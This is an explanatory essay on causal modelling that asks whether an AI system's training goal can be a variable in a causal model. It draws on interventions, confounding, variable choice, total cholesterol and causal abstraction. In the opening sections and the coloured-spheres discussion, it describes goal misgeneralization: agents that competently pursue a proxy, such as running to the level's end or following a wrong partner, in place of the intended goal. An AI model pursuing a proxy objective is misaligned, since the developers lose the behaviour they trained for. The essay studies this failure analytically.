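# Whether an AI system's training goal is a variable in a causal model of its environment

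## Causal models, interventions and the goals given to AI systems

When a trained AI system pursues the wrong goal, a common explanation is that the wrong goal was "confounded" with the right one during training. The developers wanted one thing, a second thing accompanied it in nearly every training run, and the system learned the second. In causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations, confounding is a relation between variables, which are quantities that differ from case to case and that something could in principle set from outside. Anyone who gives this explanation assumes that a goal is such a variable, which is surprisingly hard to make sense of for some of the things people call goals.

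### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it for reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts an agent so that its actions earn more reward. The reward function R assigns a number to each step based on the agent's state, its action and the state that followed. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if, when conditions change, it earns little reward under R but still acts competently, as if maximising a different reward function R′. In the best-known experiment, an agent earned its reward in training by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

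To define "competently", Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory: that it came from an agent with some objective, or from a "device", a fixed rule for choosing actions with no objective behind it. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent explanation makes the trajectories more probable on average. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this definition as semi-formal, which seems fair, since the result depends on the prior probabilities assigned to each objective and each device. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted a definition that covers any learning system. For them, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. They also require that the system be capable of the intended task in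 the new conditions.

Neither definition mentions confounding. Langosco and colleagues write that the proxy correlates with the intended objective in training and later stops doing so, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise describes the two goals in the coin game as strongly correlated during training. "Correlated" is a weaker term than "confounded", and showing how much weaker requires a causal model.

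### Observing a value and setting it

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others, including what happens when something outside the model sets one of them. Take air pressure, a barometer and a storm, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Let Z = 1 on days of low pressure, X = 1 when the barometer's needle points to "low", and Y = 1 when there is a storm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rules are these:

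- Z := 1 on half of all days, and 0 on the rest
- X := Z on 90% of days, and 1 − Z on the other 10%, when the needle sticks
- Y := 1 with probability 0.6 if Z = 1, and with probability 0.1 if Z = 0

The chance elements in the three rules are independent of one another. The sign ":=" means that the value on the left is computed from the values on the right, however those values arose. X does not appear in the rule for Y, so in this model the needle has no effect on the weather.

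Suppose the barometer's needle points to "low" on 500 of 1,000 days, and the pressure really is low on 450 of those 500. Storms come on 270 of the 450 low-pressure days and on 5 of the other 50, so the chance of a storm given a "low" reading is 275 in 500, or 55%. Given a "high" reading, it is 15%. Now suppose someone opens the case and pins the needle to "low" every day. This doesn't change the pressure, which is still low on half the days. Storms come on 300 of those 500 days and on 50 of the other 500, so the chance of a storm is 35%. Pinning the needle to "high" also gives 35%. If X = 1 is a "low" reading and Y = 1 is a storm, then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.55 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.35, where do(X = 1) means that something outside the model sets X to 1, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.

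Two formulas show where the gap comes from:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

Both sums run over the values of Z and differ only in the last factor. The second holds when Z is the only common cause of X and Y. A "low" reading raises the weight on Z = 1 from 0.5 to 0.9 because it is evidence about the pressure. If someone pins the needle, the weight stays at 0.5, since the reading then gives no evidence about the pressure.

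Two variables are confounded when a common cause produces some or all of the association between them. In the barometer example, air pressure produces all of it. Suppose instead that in one town a "low" reading sends up a cloud-seeding plane, which adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a storm. Storms now follow 65% of "low" readings and 15% of "high" ones, a difference of 50 points. Pinning the needle to "low" instead of "high" raises the chance of a storm from 35% to 45%, so the needle's effect, through the plane, accounts for 10 of the 50 points and the pressure accounts for the other 40. A gap between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) usually indicates confounding, but it would also appear if storms moved the needle, so the gap alone doesn't show where the association comes from.

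Forcing X to take a value counts as an intervention only if it meets certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four, which go back to work by the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. The intervention alone must fix X. It must not affect Y except through X, as happens when merely being given a pill makes patients feel better. It must not depend on anything that affects Y by a route that bypasses X, which rules out an experimenter who checks the pressure before setting the needle. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged.

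Accounts of intervention differ on whether an intervention has to be possible. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account, one replaces the rule for X with X := x and works out the rest, without asking whether anything could bring that about. On a stricter account, the intervention must be described coherently enough to work out what would follow, even if no one could physically carry it out. The difference matters for goals because anyone can write do(G = 1) for a goal G, even when the expression describes no definite change.

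### How AI researchers use the word

Much machine learning research uses "confounded" in the standard sense. In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the confounder is wind, which affects both the action in the recorded demonstrations and the next state, so a learner that cannot observe the wind will misjudge what the action achieves. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses do-notation to describe confounding as a difference between the observed and interventional distributions.

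Elsewhere the usage is looser. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the brake light on a dashboard as a confounding variable for a system that learns to drive by imitation, on the ground that the light correlates with braking a moment later. But the light is a poor candidate for a common cause. Something on the road made the driver brake, the braking lit the light, and the same obstacle keeps the driver's foot down. The light is one of the two confounded variables, and the confounder is the obstacle. (The same work adds that one can model such cases with a hidden common cause, so the slip is probably only verbal.)

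Including a variable in a causal diagram without specifying how to set it does little harm when the variable is a brake light, because everyone knows what it would mean to switch the light on by hand. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a harder case. It studies reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate a chatbot's answers. Its diagram has one node for the factors of an answer that carry the information essential to its reward, and another for spurious factors such as length. Length looks like something one can set, because an editor can pad an answer. It is much less clear what it would mean to set the essential factors while leaving length and style alone, and giving those factors their own node does not settle the question.

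### Which quantities should be variables

Philosophers call the question of which variables to use in a causal model the problem of variable choice. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, starts by observing that researchers who describe the same system with different variables will often reach different conclusions about what causes what in it. Michael Strevens, whose objection Kevin McCain discusses, argues that if X contributes to Y only relative to a chosen set of variables, then facts about causation depend on one's perspective. Woodward accepts that the choice of variables depends on the aims of an inquiry, but only on broad aims such as causal explanation. In his view, once that aim is set, the system under study determines which variables serve it well.

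Woodward defends several criteria for choosing variables, and two matter most for goals. First, setting a variable to a value should have determinate effects. Total cholesterol is the standard example of a variable that fails this test, because people can reach the same total in several ways with different results. Second, it should be possible to set each variable to any of its values whatever values the others have, which fails for quantities that overlap by definition. Woodward also favours variables that have stable causal relations as circumstances change, that allow a graph with few arrows, and that people can measure and manipulate. These are matters of degree, and a goal could do badly on them and still be a usable variable. Failing either of the first two criteria is more serious, because do(X = x) may then not describe a definite change.

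Dong argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well-defined only with respect to a particular effect, so a variable that is useless for studying heart disease may be fine for studying something else. Dong would therefore replace the question "Is X a cause?" with the question of whether to use X as a cause in a given study. Dong also warns, in a point that bears directly on goals, that the standard definition of a causal effect assumes that the variables have no logical or other non-causal ties to one another. Where they do, the effect of one on the other is undefined.

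How much trouble a bad choice of variables can cause is clearest in a deliberately trivial system from Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. Two particles sit on a line at positions P1 and P2. Across a population of such pairs the positions are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and each particle stays where it is. The causal graph could hardly be simpler: each position depends on its own earlier value and on nothing else. Now describe the same pairs with two other quantities:

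C = 2·P1 + P2

D = P1 + 2·P2

C and D together carry the same information as P1 and P2, since P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3. But C and D each have variance 5 and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 0.8. C does not cause D, since setting C and leaving D alone has no later effect on D, and D does not cause C for the same reason. They also have no common cause. P1 and P2 do not cause C or D, because C and D at a given moment are sums of the positions at that moment, and a sum is not an effect of its terms.

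Whether an intervention is local also depends on the description, because changing one variable in either description changes both variables in the other. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes only P1, but C drops to 3 and D to 6. Conversely, if C = 1 and D = 3, setting C to 0 while holding D fixed requires moving P1 from −1/3 to −1 and P2 from 5/3 to 2.

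The graph itself becomes more complicated when the system contains real causation. Suppose A causes B by the rule B := 3A + e, where e is an independent disturbance, and define C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. Spirtes shows that once the system has settled, the rule for C contains D and the rule for D contains C. The single arrow from A to B becomes a loop between C and D, with correlated disturbances. Spirtes knew of no procedure that could reliably recover such a graph from data.

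Spirtes accepts the intuition that positions are the right variables for the particles, which occupy separate regions of space, so that one can push either without touching the other, but doubts that it extends to other cases. Inflation and gross domestic product do not occupy separate regions, and neither do two traits of one personality or two goals scored on the same run of an agent. In the example, C and D also pass the second of Woodward's tests, since one can set C to any value with D at any value, yet they are strongly correlated without being confounded. So even a goal and a proxy that one can set separately may be correlated throughout training for a reason other than a common cause.

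### Three things "the goal" can name

Part of the difficulty is that "the goal" can refer to a feature of the environment, a record of success or a rule for scoring. An experiment by Shah and colleagues contains all three. An agent in a simulated world earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. The order changes from run to run, and the agent does not know it at the start. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers swap in a partner that takes a wrong order, the agent follows that one too and is repeatedly penalised.

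An environment feature is a property of the surroundings that is fixed before the agent acts. The correct order and the partner's route are both environment features. In training, the order sets the route (route := order), and the researchers' swap replaces that rule with another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats changes of conditions generally in this way, as interventions that give variables new distributions. The order also determines where the rewards are, so it is a common cause of the route and the rewards, which are therefore confounded in the textbook sense. Seeing the partner head for the yellow sphere is evidence of a reward there, unless someone sent the partner there by hand.

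A success variable records whether a run met a goal. Let V = 1 if the agent visited the spheres in the correct order, and F = 1 if it visited them in the partner's order. V is computed from the trajectory and the correct order, and F from the same trajectory and the partner's route. In training the order and the route coincide, so V equals F on every run. Spirtes gives a parallel example. In a population where every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" are the same function, even though they differ in meaning. The only way to set V to 0 and leave F at 1 is to change the correct order or the partner's route, which are features of the environment. Changing the trajectory alone cannot do this, because while the order and the route coincide, any change to the trajectory that sets V to 0 also sets F to 0. V also does not exist independently of the trajectory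 and the correct order. It depends on them as C depends on the two positions, which is the kind of non-causal dependence that Dong warns about.

The reward function is different again. It is the rule that assigns the scores, and it stays the same from the first training run to the last. A thing that never varies cannot correlate with anything. When Langosco and colleagues write that a proxy R′ correlates with the intended objective R, what correlates are the scores that the two rules give to the same behaviour. A reward function can vary in other settings, of course. Developers can train a second agent with a different one, which is a perfectly good intervention on the training process. And an observer who is unsure what an agent is after can spread probability over many reward functions and update on a trajectory τ, as Langosco and colleagues do:

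P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) · P(R)

In this case R varies across the observer's hypotheses, and in the previous case it varies across training projects. R doesn't vary in either case across the training runs in which the proxy and the goal are supposed to have been confounded.

Anyone who says that a proxy was confounded with the goal must therefore first specify which of these they mean by "the goal". The test is then whether something can set it from outside, separately from the proxy. The barometer passes this test easily, but V does not.

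## Total cholesterol: a variable that can be set in more than one way

Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms: low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which seems to protect against it. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two. Spirtes and Scheines use this example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* to show that a quantity can be easy to measure and still have no definite effect when someone changes it.

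### Two ways to reach a medium total

In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if exactly one is high. No confounder affects both cholesterol and heart disease. The example has two versions, which differ only in the probabilities of heart disease. In the first, HDL and LDL have opposite effects. In the second, which is medically false but useful, they have the same effect, so only the total matters. Both versions also include a "Disease 1", which depends only on HDL.

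| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Heart disease (opposite effects) | Heart disease (same effect) | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Suppose a doctor wants to bring a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The doctor can only do this by setting the levels of HDL and LDL, and two combinations give a medium total. In the opposite-effects version, high HDL with low LDL gives a heart-disease probability of 0.1, while low HDL with high LDL gives 0.8. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so setting the total to medium could put the patient's risk well below or well above that. Setting the total is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, meaning that there are several ways to give the variable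 the chosen value and they have different effects.

Observation gives a third number. Of every 44 people with a medium total, 12 have high HDL and 32 have high LDL, so their chance of heart disease is (12 × 0.1 + 32 × 0.8)/44, or about 0.61. That is a good prediction for a stranger whose total happens to be medium, but it is not the chance that results from either way of bringing someone to a medium total.

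In the same-effect version, both combinations give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so the doctor's choice between them doesn't affect that risk. Spirtes and Scheines call the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease "determinate" in this case. The effect on Disease 1 is still indeterminate, because reaching a medium total through HDL gives a probability of 0.9 and reaching it through LDL gives 0.2. This supports Dong's point that whether an intervention is well-defined depends on the effect under study.

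### Why a randomised trial does not reveal the problem

Spirtes and Scheines accept three answers to the question of what setting the total to medium does in the opposite-effects version. One can give the whole range (0.1 or 0.8), put probabilities on the two methods and average, or say that one can't tell. They consider a single number without a warning misleading, and a randomised trial produces such a number.

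Random assignment makes the patients in the two arms of a trial alike, but it doesn't control how the treatment changes total cholesterol. If everyone in the treatment arm takes a drug that raises HDL and keeps LDL low, the trial will find a 10% rate of heart disease, and the data won't show that a different drug could produce the same total with a rate of 80%. An equally well-run trial of the other drug could find the 80% rate. More patients would only make both numbers more precise. According to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, experiments with diets conflicted in a similar way, with some finding that higher total cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease and others finding that it lowered it.

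Repeating the trial with a different method would expose the ambiguity. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, recommend this kind of check generally. They argue that if a causal model of an outcome fails to carry over to new conditions that leave the mechanisms intact, either some of its variables do not cause the outcome or its variables have the wrong granularity.

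Algorithms that infer causes from observational data can go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers measure total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and a Disease 2 that depends only on LDL. Disease 1 and Disease 2 are each correlated with the total but independent of each other. If the total caused Disease 1, whatever links the total to Disease 2 would also link the two diseases. So an algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations concludes that the total has no effect on Disease 1. Yet raising the total by raising HDL increases the probability of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9. Spirtes and Scheines show that the correct output is "can't tell" once the algorithm allows for ambiguous manipulations. In the same-effect version, heart disease is independent of both other diseases among people with the same total. This extra information makes it possible to recover the effect of the total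 on heart disease even without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous.

### Dong's criterion

Dong turns the example into a criterion with two parts. An intervention on X is well-defined for a study of X's effect on Y if and only if:

- the effect of X on Y is sufficiently determinate under ideal interventions on X, which need only be conceivable
- the researchers can identify that effect from the intervention they have, directly or by some indirect method

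The opposite-effects version fails the first part, so better data will not help. Dong intends the word "sufficiently" to leave room for judgement. Summary variables are often easier to measure than their components and cover more cases, so a researcher may reasonably accept some ambiguity to use them. In one of Dong's examples, two habitats with the same biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently, so raising biodiversity has no single effect on stability in general. It may have a single effect among ecosystems with similar interactions.

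Dong insists that the misleading association between total cholesterol and heart disease is not confounding and that adjusting for confounders cannot remove it. Suppose an analyst adjusts for HDL by comparing only people with the same HDL level. Total cholesterol then looks harmful, because the risk rises from 0.4 to 0.8 between low and medium totals among people with low HDL, and from 0.1 to 0.3 between medium and high totals among people with high HDL. If the analyst adjusts for LDL instead, the risk falls as the total rises, from 0.4 to 0.1 among people with low LDL and from 0.8 to 0.3 among people with high LDL, so total cholesterol looks protective. Neither result measures an effect of total cholesterol itself. With HDL fixed, the total can change only if LDL does, so the analyst has measured the effect of LDL.

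*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for economics, where researchers often add several treatments together. Most of its results assume no selection, meaning that the people who get different treatments are comparable from the start. Even then, the effects of the combined treatment are hard to interpret, because a comparison between two totals can mix comparisons between quite different sets of components. Dong recommends dropping the total in severe cases and using its components as separate variables.

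### Three rival proposals

Dong compares this criterion with three others. The statistician Paul Holland would allow only treatments as causes, meaning things an experimenter could in principle assign to a subject, such as a drug or a diet. This rule excludes total cholesterol because it is an attribute of a person. Dong finds the rule too strict because it also excludes LDL, as well as mass and chemical composition, which have well-defined effects in many sciences. It would also settle the question of goals too quickly, since having met a goal is an attribute of a run and never a treatment.

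Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman require consistency, meaning that every way of setting X to x should lead to roughly the same distribution of Y. In their example, one trial reduces obesity through exercise and another through diet. They expect lower mortality in the exercise trial, and conclude that researchers who want to inform policy may do better to study exercise and diet. Dong agrees that inconsistent results are a warning but thinks they can have two different sources. Obesity may have no single effect on mortality, just as total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. Or exercise may also prolong life in ways that don't depend on obesity, in which case the trials' results would differ even if obesity had a definite effect. Exercise would then not be a proper intervention on obesity, but researchers may be able to correct for this by estimating exercise's separate benefit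 and subtracting it.

That correction can't be made for total cholesterol, because HDL and LDL are its components, not a separate causal path that bypasses it. Subtracting their effects would leave nothing to study.

Pearl, who defines effects by do(X = x), attributes conflicting trial results to imperfect interventions in practice. This is a good answer for obesity, if obesity has a definite effect, but not for total cholesterol, because even an ideal intervention has to produce some combination of HDL and LDL. Replacing the sum with "total := medium", as if it were an ordinary rule, would leave HDL and LDL at their old values, so the "total" would no longer be their total. Dong expects Pearl to accept most of this, and objects mainly that Pearl is too relaxed about variables whose definition people dispute.

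Dong's version seems the most useful of the four for thinking about goals, because it distinguishes a defect in the variable from a defect in the experiment. Its weakness is that "sufficiently determinate" is imprecise.

### When a coarse model agrees with a detailed one

For a precise condition one can turn to causal abstraction, the study of when a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one about the effects of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues start with a detailed model X, a coarse model Y and a list of permitted interventions for each. A function τ converts every detailed state into a coarse one. For cholesterol, τ adds HDL and LDL together and leaves heart disease as it is. A second function, ω, converts every permitted intervention on the detailed model into one on the coarse model. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every permitted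 intervention i,

τ(P_X under do(i)) = P_Y under do(ω(i))

On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result. On the right, we first translate the intervention into the coarse model and then work out the result there. Both routes must give the same probabilities.

Every intervention on the coarse model must also correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that it describes something one could actually do. In addition, ω must preserve order, meaning that if one intervention includes everything another does, its translation must include everything the other's translation does. Without this requirement, leaving the detailed system alone could count as an intervention in the coarse model.

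The opposite-effects version fails as follows:

1. Let a be do(HDL = high, LDL = low), and let b be do(HDL = low, LDL = high).
2. Carry out each in the detailed model and summarise. After a, the total is medium and the probability of heart disease is 0.1. After b, the total is medium and the probability is 0.8.
3. Both a and b must translate into do(total = medium), because no other intervention on the coarse model makes the total medium for certain while leaving heart disease to chance.
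4. The coarse model has only one distribution for do(total = medium). It would have to put the probability of heart disease at both 0.1 and 0.8, which no rule can do.

In the same-effect version, a and b both lead to a medium total and a 0.3 probability of heart disease. The coarse model needs only a rule that sets this probability to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high. With that rule, the two routes give the same result.

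They agree as long as the permitted interventions set HDL and LDL together. Setting HDL to high and leaving LDL alone makes the total medium in 60% of people and high in 40%, and no way of setting the total produces that mixture. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions are permitted, and their positive result about averages also holds only for certain interventions. Suppose many causes affect many outcomes linearly, and the interventions set all the causes together, all the outcomes together, or both. Then the average of the causes is a legitimate variable for predicting the average outcome if a one-unit increase in any of the causes adds the same amount to the sum of the outcomes. HDL and LDL are far from meeting that condition because they have opposite effects.

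Total cholesterol may not belong in a causal graph at all. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) examines a version in which both forms of cholesterol vary continuously and their total is correlated with heart disease. It argues that an arrow in either direction between the total and heart disease gives wrong predictions about interventions. The correlation comes from adding together two quantities that affect the disease differently, rather than from the common cause one would ordinarily suspect.

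### Stricter conditions

The definition of exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) take two unrelated models, allow no intervention in either except doing nothing, and give a single background situation in each model probability one. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of stricter definitions.

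The first, "uniform transformation", requires the agreement to hold for every probability distribution over the background factors. Even the same-effect version of the cholesterol example can fail this condition. Both ways of reaching a medium total give 30% of people heart disease, but these may not be the same people. Perhaps 30% would fall ill with high HDL and low LDL, and a different 30% with low HDL and high LDL. The averages would match and the transformation would be exact. But in a population made up only of the first group, one method would make everyone ill and the other no one, so the transformation would not be uniform. Whether total cholesterol is a good variable therefore depends on whether one wants to predict rates in a fixed population or a particular patient's outcome. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) considers cholesterol at this individual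 level. In its opposite-effects version, one patient with fixed background factors gets heart disease under one way of reaching the medium total and stays healthy under the other.

The next definition, "τ-abstraction", removes the freedom to choose ω, because that freedom can relate models with different causal structures. Suppose that X₁ causes X₂ by the rule X₂ := X₁ in one model, and that the two variables are unrelated in another. Suppose also that the only permitted interventions set X₁ alone in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. If ω translates "set X₁" into "set X₁ and X₂", each intervention has the same result as its translation. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first contains any causation between the variables. Beckers and Halpern therefore compute ω from τ. An intervention on the detailed model translates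 into setting the total to medium only if the states it leaves possible are exactly those with a medium total. The intervention do(HDL = high) alone has no translation, so nobody has to exclude it by hand.

A "strong" abstraction must also make every intervention on the coarse model available. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats this as the ordinary case of causal abstraction, but the requirement can be hard to meet. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, and then more coarsely by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of the two energies possible, so it translates into no intervention on the coarse model, even though changing the mass changes the energies. The coarse description works only if velocity, height and mass are set together. Finally, a "constructive" abstraction sorts the detailed variables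 into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from one group. Total cholesterol has this form because HDL and LDL feed into the total and into no other coarse variable. Two goals scored on the same run do not, because both depend on the same trajectory.

### Saying how the variable will be set

All these definitions require that different ways of setting a coarse variable have the same effect. Real summary variables seldom meet this requirement exactly. To address this, Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, require whoever builds the coarse model to also state how people will carry out each intervention. The model builder does this with an "intervention kernel", which assigns to each coarse intervention a probability distribution over detailed ones. If doctors change total cholesterol only by prescribing a few diets with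 similar effects on HDL and LDL, the kernel assigns probability only to those diets.

In the opposite-effects version, let q be the share of cases in which doctors reach a medium total through high HDL. Then

P(heart disease | do(total = medium)) = 0.1q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.7q

If every doctor uses HDL, q is 1 and the answer is 0.1. If half do, q is 0.5 and the answer is 0.45. The question about total cholesterol now has a definite answer, but only because we assumed what share of doctors use HDL.

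Rischel and Weichwald then measure how far the coarse model's predictions are from those of the detailed model, using a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1. They chose this distance because when someone simplifies a model in two steps, the total error is at most the sum of the two errors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more familiar measure, lacks this property. In their example with two air conditioners, it gives errors of 0.22 and 0.39 for the separate steps but 1.52 overall.

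A kernel that mixes interventions with very different effects doesn't always produce a large error, though they expect it to. If doctors happen to use the two methods in the proportions found in the population, so that q = 12/44, the formula gives about 0.61. This matches the observed rate among people with a medium total, so a coarse model in which the total causes heart disease has no error. But each patient's risk is either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which method the doctor uses, so by giving a definite average, the kernel can hide the ambiguity it was meant to expose.

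*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that do(total = medium) might mean fixing HDL and LDL at chosen levels, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Or it might mean forcing only their sum to the right value, so that diet and genes still influence how it divides between the two. The expression fits either reading, so one also has to state which is meant.

Whether a relation counts as confounded can depend on how a variable is set. In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) imagine two identical shops that sell the same two products. Suppose the products cost 1 and 3 euros, and their sales are independent and equally variable. In past data, each additional item sold goes with 2 more euros of revenue on average. The owner of shop A raises total sales while keeping the mix of products that usually goes with each total, and revenue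 rises by 2 euros per item, as in the past data. The owner of shop B raises total sales by advertising only the expensive product, and revenue rises by 3 euros per item. Zhu and colleagues call two summary variables confounded when setting one to a value gives a different result from observing that value. By that standard, total sales and revenue are confounded for B but not for A, although the shops and their past data are identical. They also show that when the detailed variables really are confounded, a suitable way of setting the summary variable can make the confounding seem to disappear.

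If confounding requires a common cause, neither shop has confounding. Dong uses the word this way, which seems better because it separates a fact about the system from a fact about the owner's methods. But under either definition, anyone who observes a gap between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) for a summary variable has to check how the intervention was done before attributing the gap to a confounder.

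### Averages with no causal direction of their own

In the examples so far only the size or the sign of an effect depended on the method. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, construct a case in which the direction of causation depends on it too. There are four quantities and two rules:

- Y₁ := X₁
- X₂ := Y₂

X₁ causes Y₁, and Y₂ causes X₂. Let X̄ be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Ȳ the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will find that raising X₁ by 2 raises both X̄ and Ȳ by 1. Raising Y₁ by 2 also raises Ȳ by 1 but does not change X̄, so they will conclude that X̄ causes Ȳ. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite and conclude, with equally good evidence, that Ȳ causes X̄.

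Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction between such averages depends on which actions are available as well as on the system itself. They suggest defining causation relative to a list of elementary actions, so that X causes Y if every action on the list either changes X while preserving the relation between X and Y, or changes that relation while preserving X. This is only a limited concession to Strevens's objection about perspective, because both observers can agree on everything about the four original quantities, including the direction of each arrow, and disagree only once they average them.

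### The test for a summary variable

*But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a variable is a good choice if changing it has the same effect however one implements the change. The post arose from AI research, where a proposed algorithm looks for agents inside a system by intervening on variables such as an agent's utility. The post's author wondered what such an intervention would mean when one can only change the weights of a neural network.

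The same test applies to any component that might replace total cholesterol. LDL, for example, can also be lowered in more than one way. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) considers whether the higher diabetes risk associated with some ways of lowering LDL comes from the lower LDL itself or from cells taking up more cholesterol through their LDL receptors. If the uptake is responsible, a drug that lowers LDL without increasing uptake could avoid the diabetes risk and keep the benefit for the heart. LDL would then be a good variable for studying heart disease but a poor one for studying diabetes. The model doesn't need to describe every atom, because it can leave out differences that don't affect the outcome.

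A summary that fails the test can still be useful. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) defends adding LDL and HDL together when the question is only whether the pair has some effect on heart disease. The sum can serve as a convenient statistic, as long as the conclusion is about the pair and not the total.

For any summary variable, including a record of whether an agent met a goal, one should ask whether all the ways of making it true have the same effect on the outcome of interest. In the experiment with coloured spheres, for example, let V be 1 if the agent visited the spheres in the correct order. An experimenter could make V equal 1 by steering the agent along the correct route, or by leaving its route alone and changing the correct order to match. Both ways have the same effect on whether the agent earns the reward for a correct sequence,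 but they probably have different effects on what it learns from the run, since training would reinforce a different route in each case.

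## Temperature and freezing: variables that overlap by definition

If a room is at 15°F, its temperature is below the freezing point of 32°F, and its water pipes may freeze. The philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss uses this example to separate two relations that look alike in data. The room's being at 15°F can cause the pipes to freeze, but it does not cause the temperature to be below freezing, because being at 15°F already includes being below freezing. This differs from the problem with total cholesterol, which was a single variable that could be set in several ways. Here, nobody can set the temperature and whether it is below freezing separately, because the second variable is defined in terms of the first.

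### What an arrow gets wrong

Suppose the temperature of a room, T, is 15, 25, 40 or 50°F, each on a quarter of days. Let B = 1 if the room is below freezing and F = 1 if the pipes freeze, with each variable 0 otherwise. In this invented example, the pipes freeze with probability 0.8 at 15°F, 0.2 at 25°F, and 0 at 40°F and 50°F.

T predicts B perfectly, so someone might draw an arrow from T to B alongside the arrow from T to F. The graph then has the same shape as the barometer example, with temperature in place of air pressure and B in place of the needle. In this graph, do(B = 0) and do(B = 1) both leave the temperature as it was, so the pipes freeze on 25% of days either way. According to the graph, keeping a room at or above freezing does nothing to protect the pipes.

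This is wrong. Setting B to 0 means keeping the room at 40 or 50°F, where the pipes never freeze. Setting B to 1 means choosing either 15°F, where they freeze 80% of the time, or 25°F, where they freeze 20% of the time. The graph makes this mistake because it allows a room to be at 15°F and not below freezing.

Deleting the arrow creates a different problem. Causal graphs normally obey the causal Markov condition, which requires each variable to be independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. So if two variables are correlated, one must cause the other or they must have a common cause. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, point out that this leads to false conclusions when one variable depends on another non-causally. Given data on people's brain states and their psychological states at the same moment, the condition would force researchers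 to conclude that one causes the other. Stern and Eva's remedy is to let an arrow stand for either kind of dependence. This accounts for the correlation, but readers then have to know which kind of dependence each arrow represents before they can use the graph to predict the effects of an intervention.

### Independent fixability

Independent fixability is Woodward's requirement that one can set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have. Hoffmann-Kolss discusses the exact definition in a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024). A set of variables satisfies independent fixability if and only if, for every combination of values that the variables can take individually, separate interventions could set all the variables to those values at the same time. A combination counts as impossible only if definitions, logic, mathematics, part-whole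 relations or supervenience rule it out, so it can be possible even if nobody has the equipment to produce it.

Temperature and freezing fail the test on half of their combinations:

| Temperature (T) | Below freezing (B = 1) | Not below freezing (B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 15°F | possible | impossible |
| 25°F | possible | impossible |
| 40°F | impossible | possible |
| 50°F | impossible | possible |

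Air pressure and the barometer's needle pass the test, because someone can pin the needle to "low" on a day of high pressure. The failure in the table occurs whenever Y is defined as f(X) and f takes more than one value, because setting X to x then leaves f(x) as the only possible value for Y.

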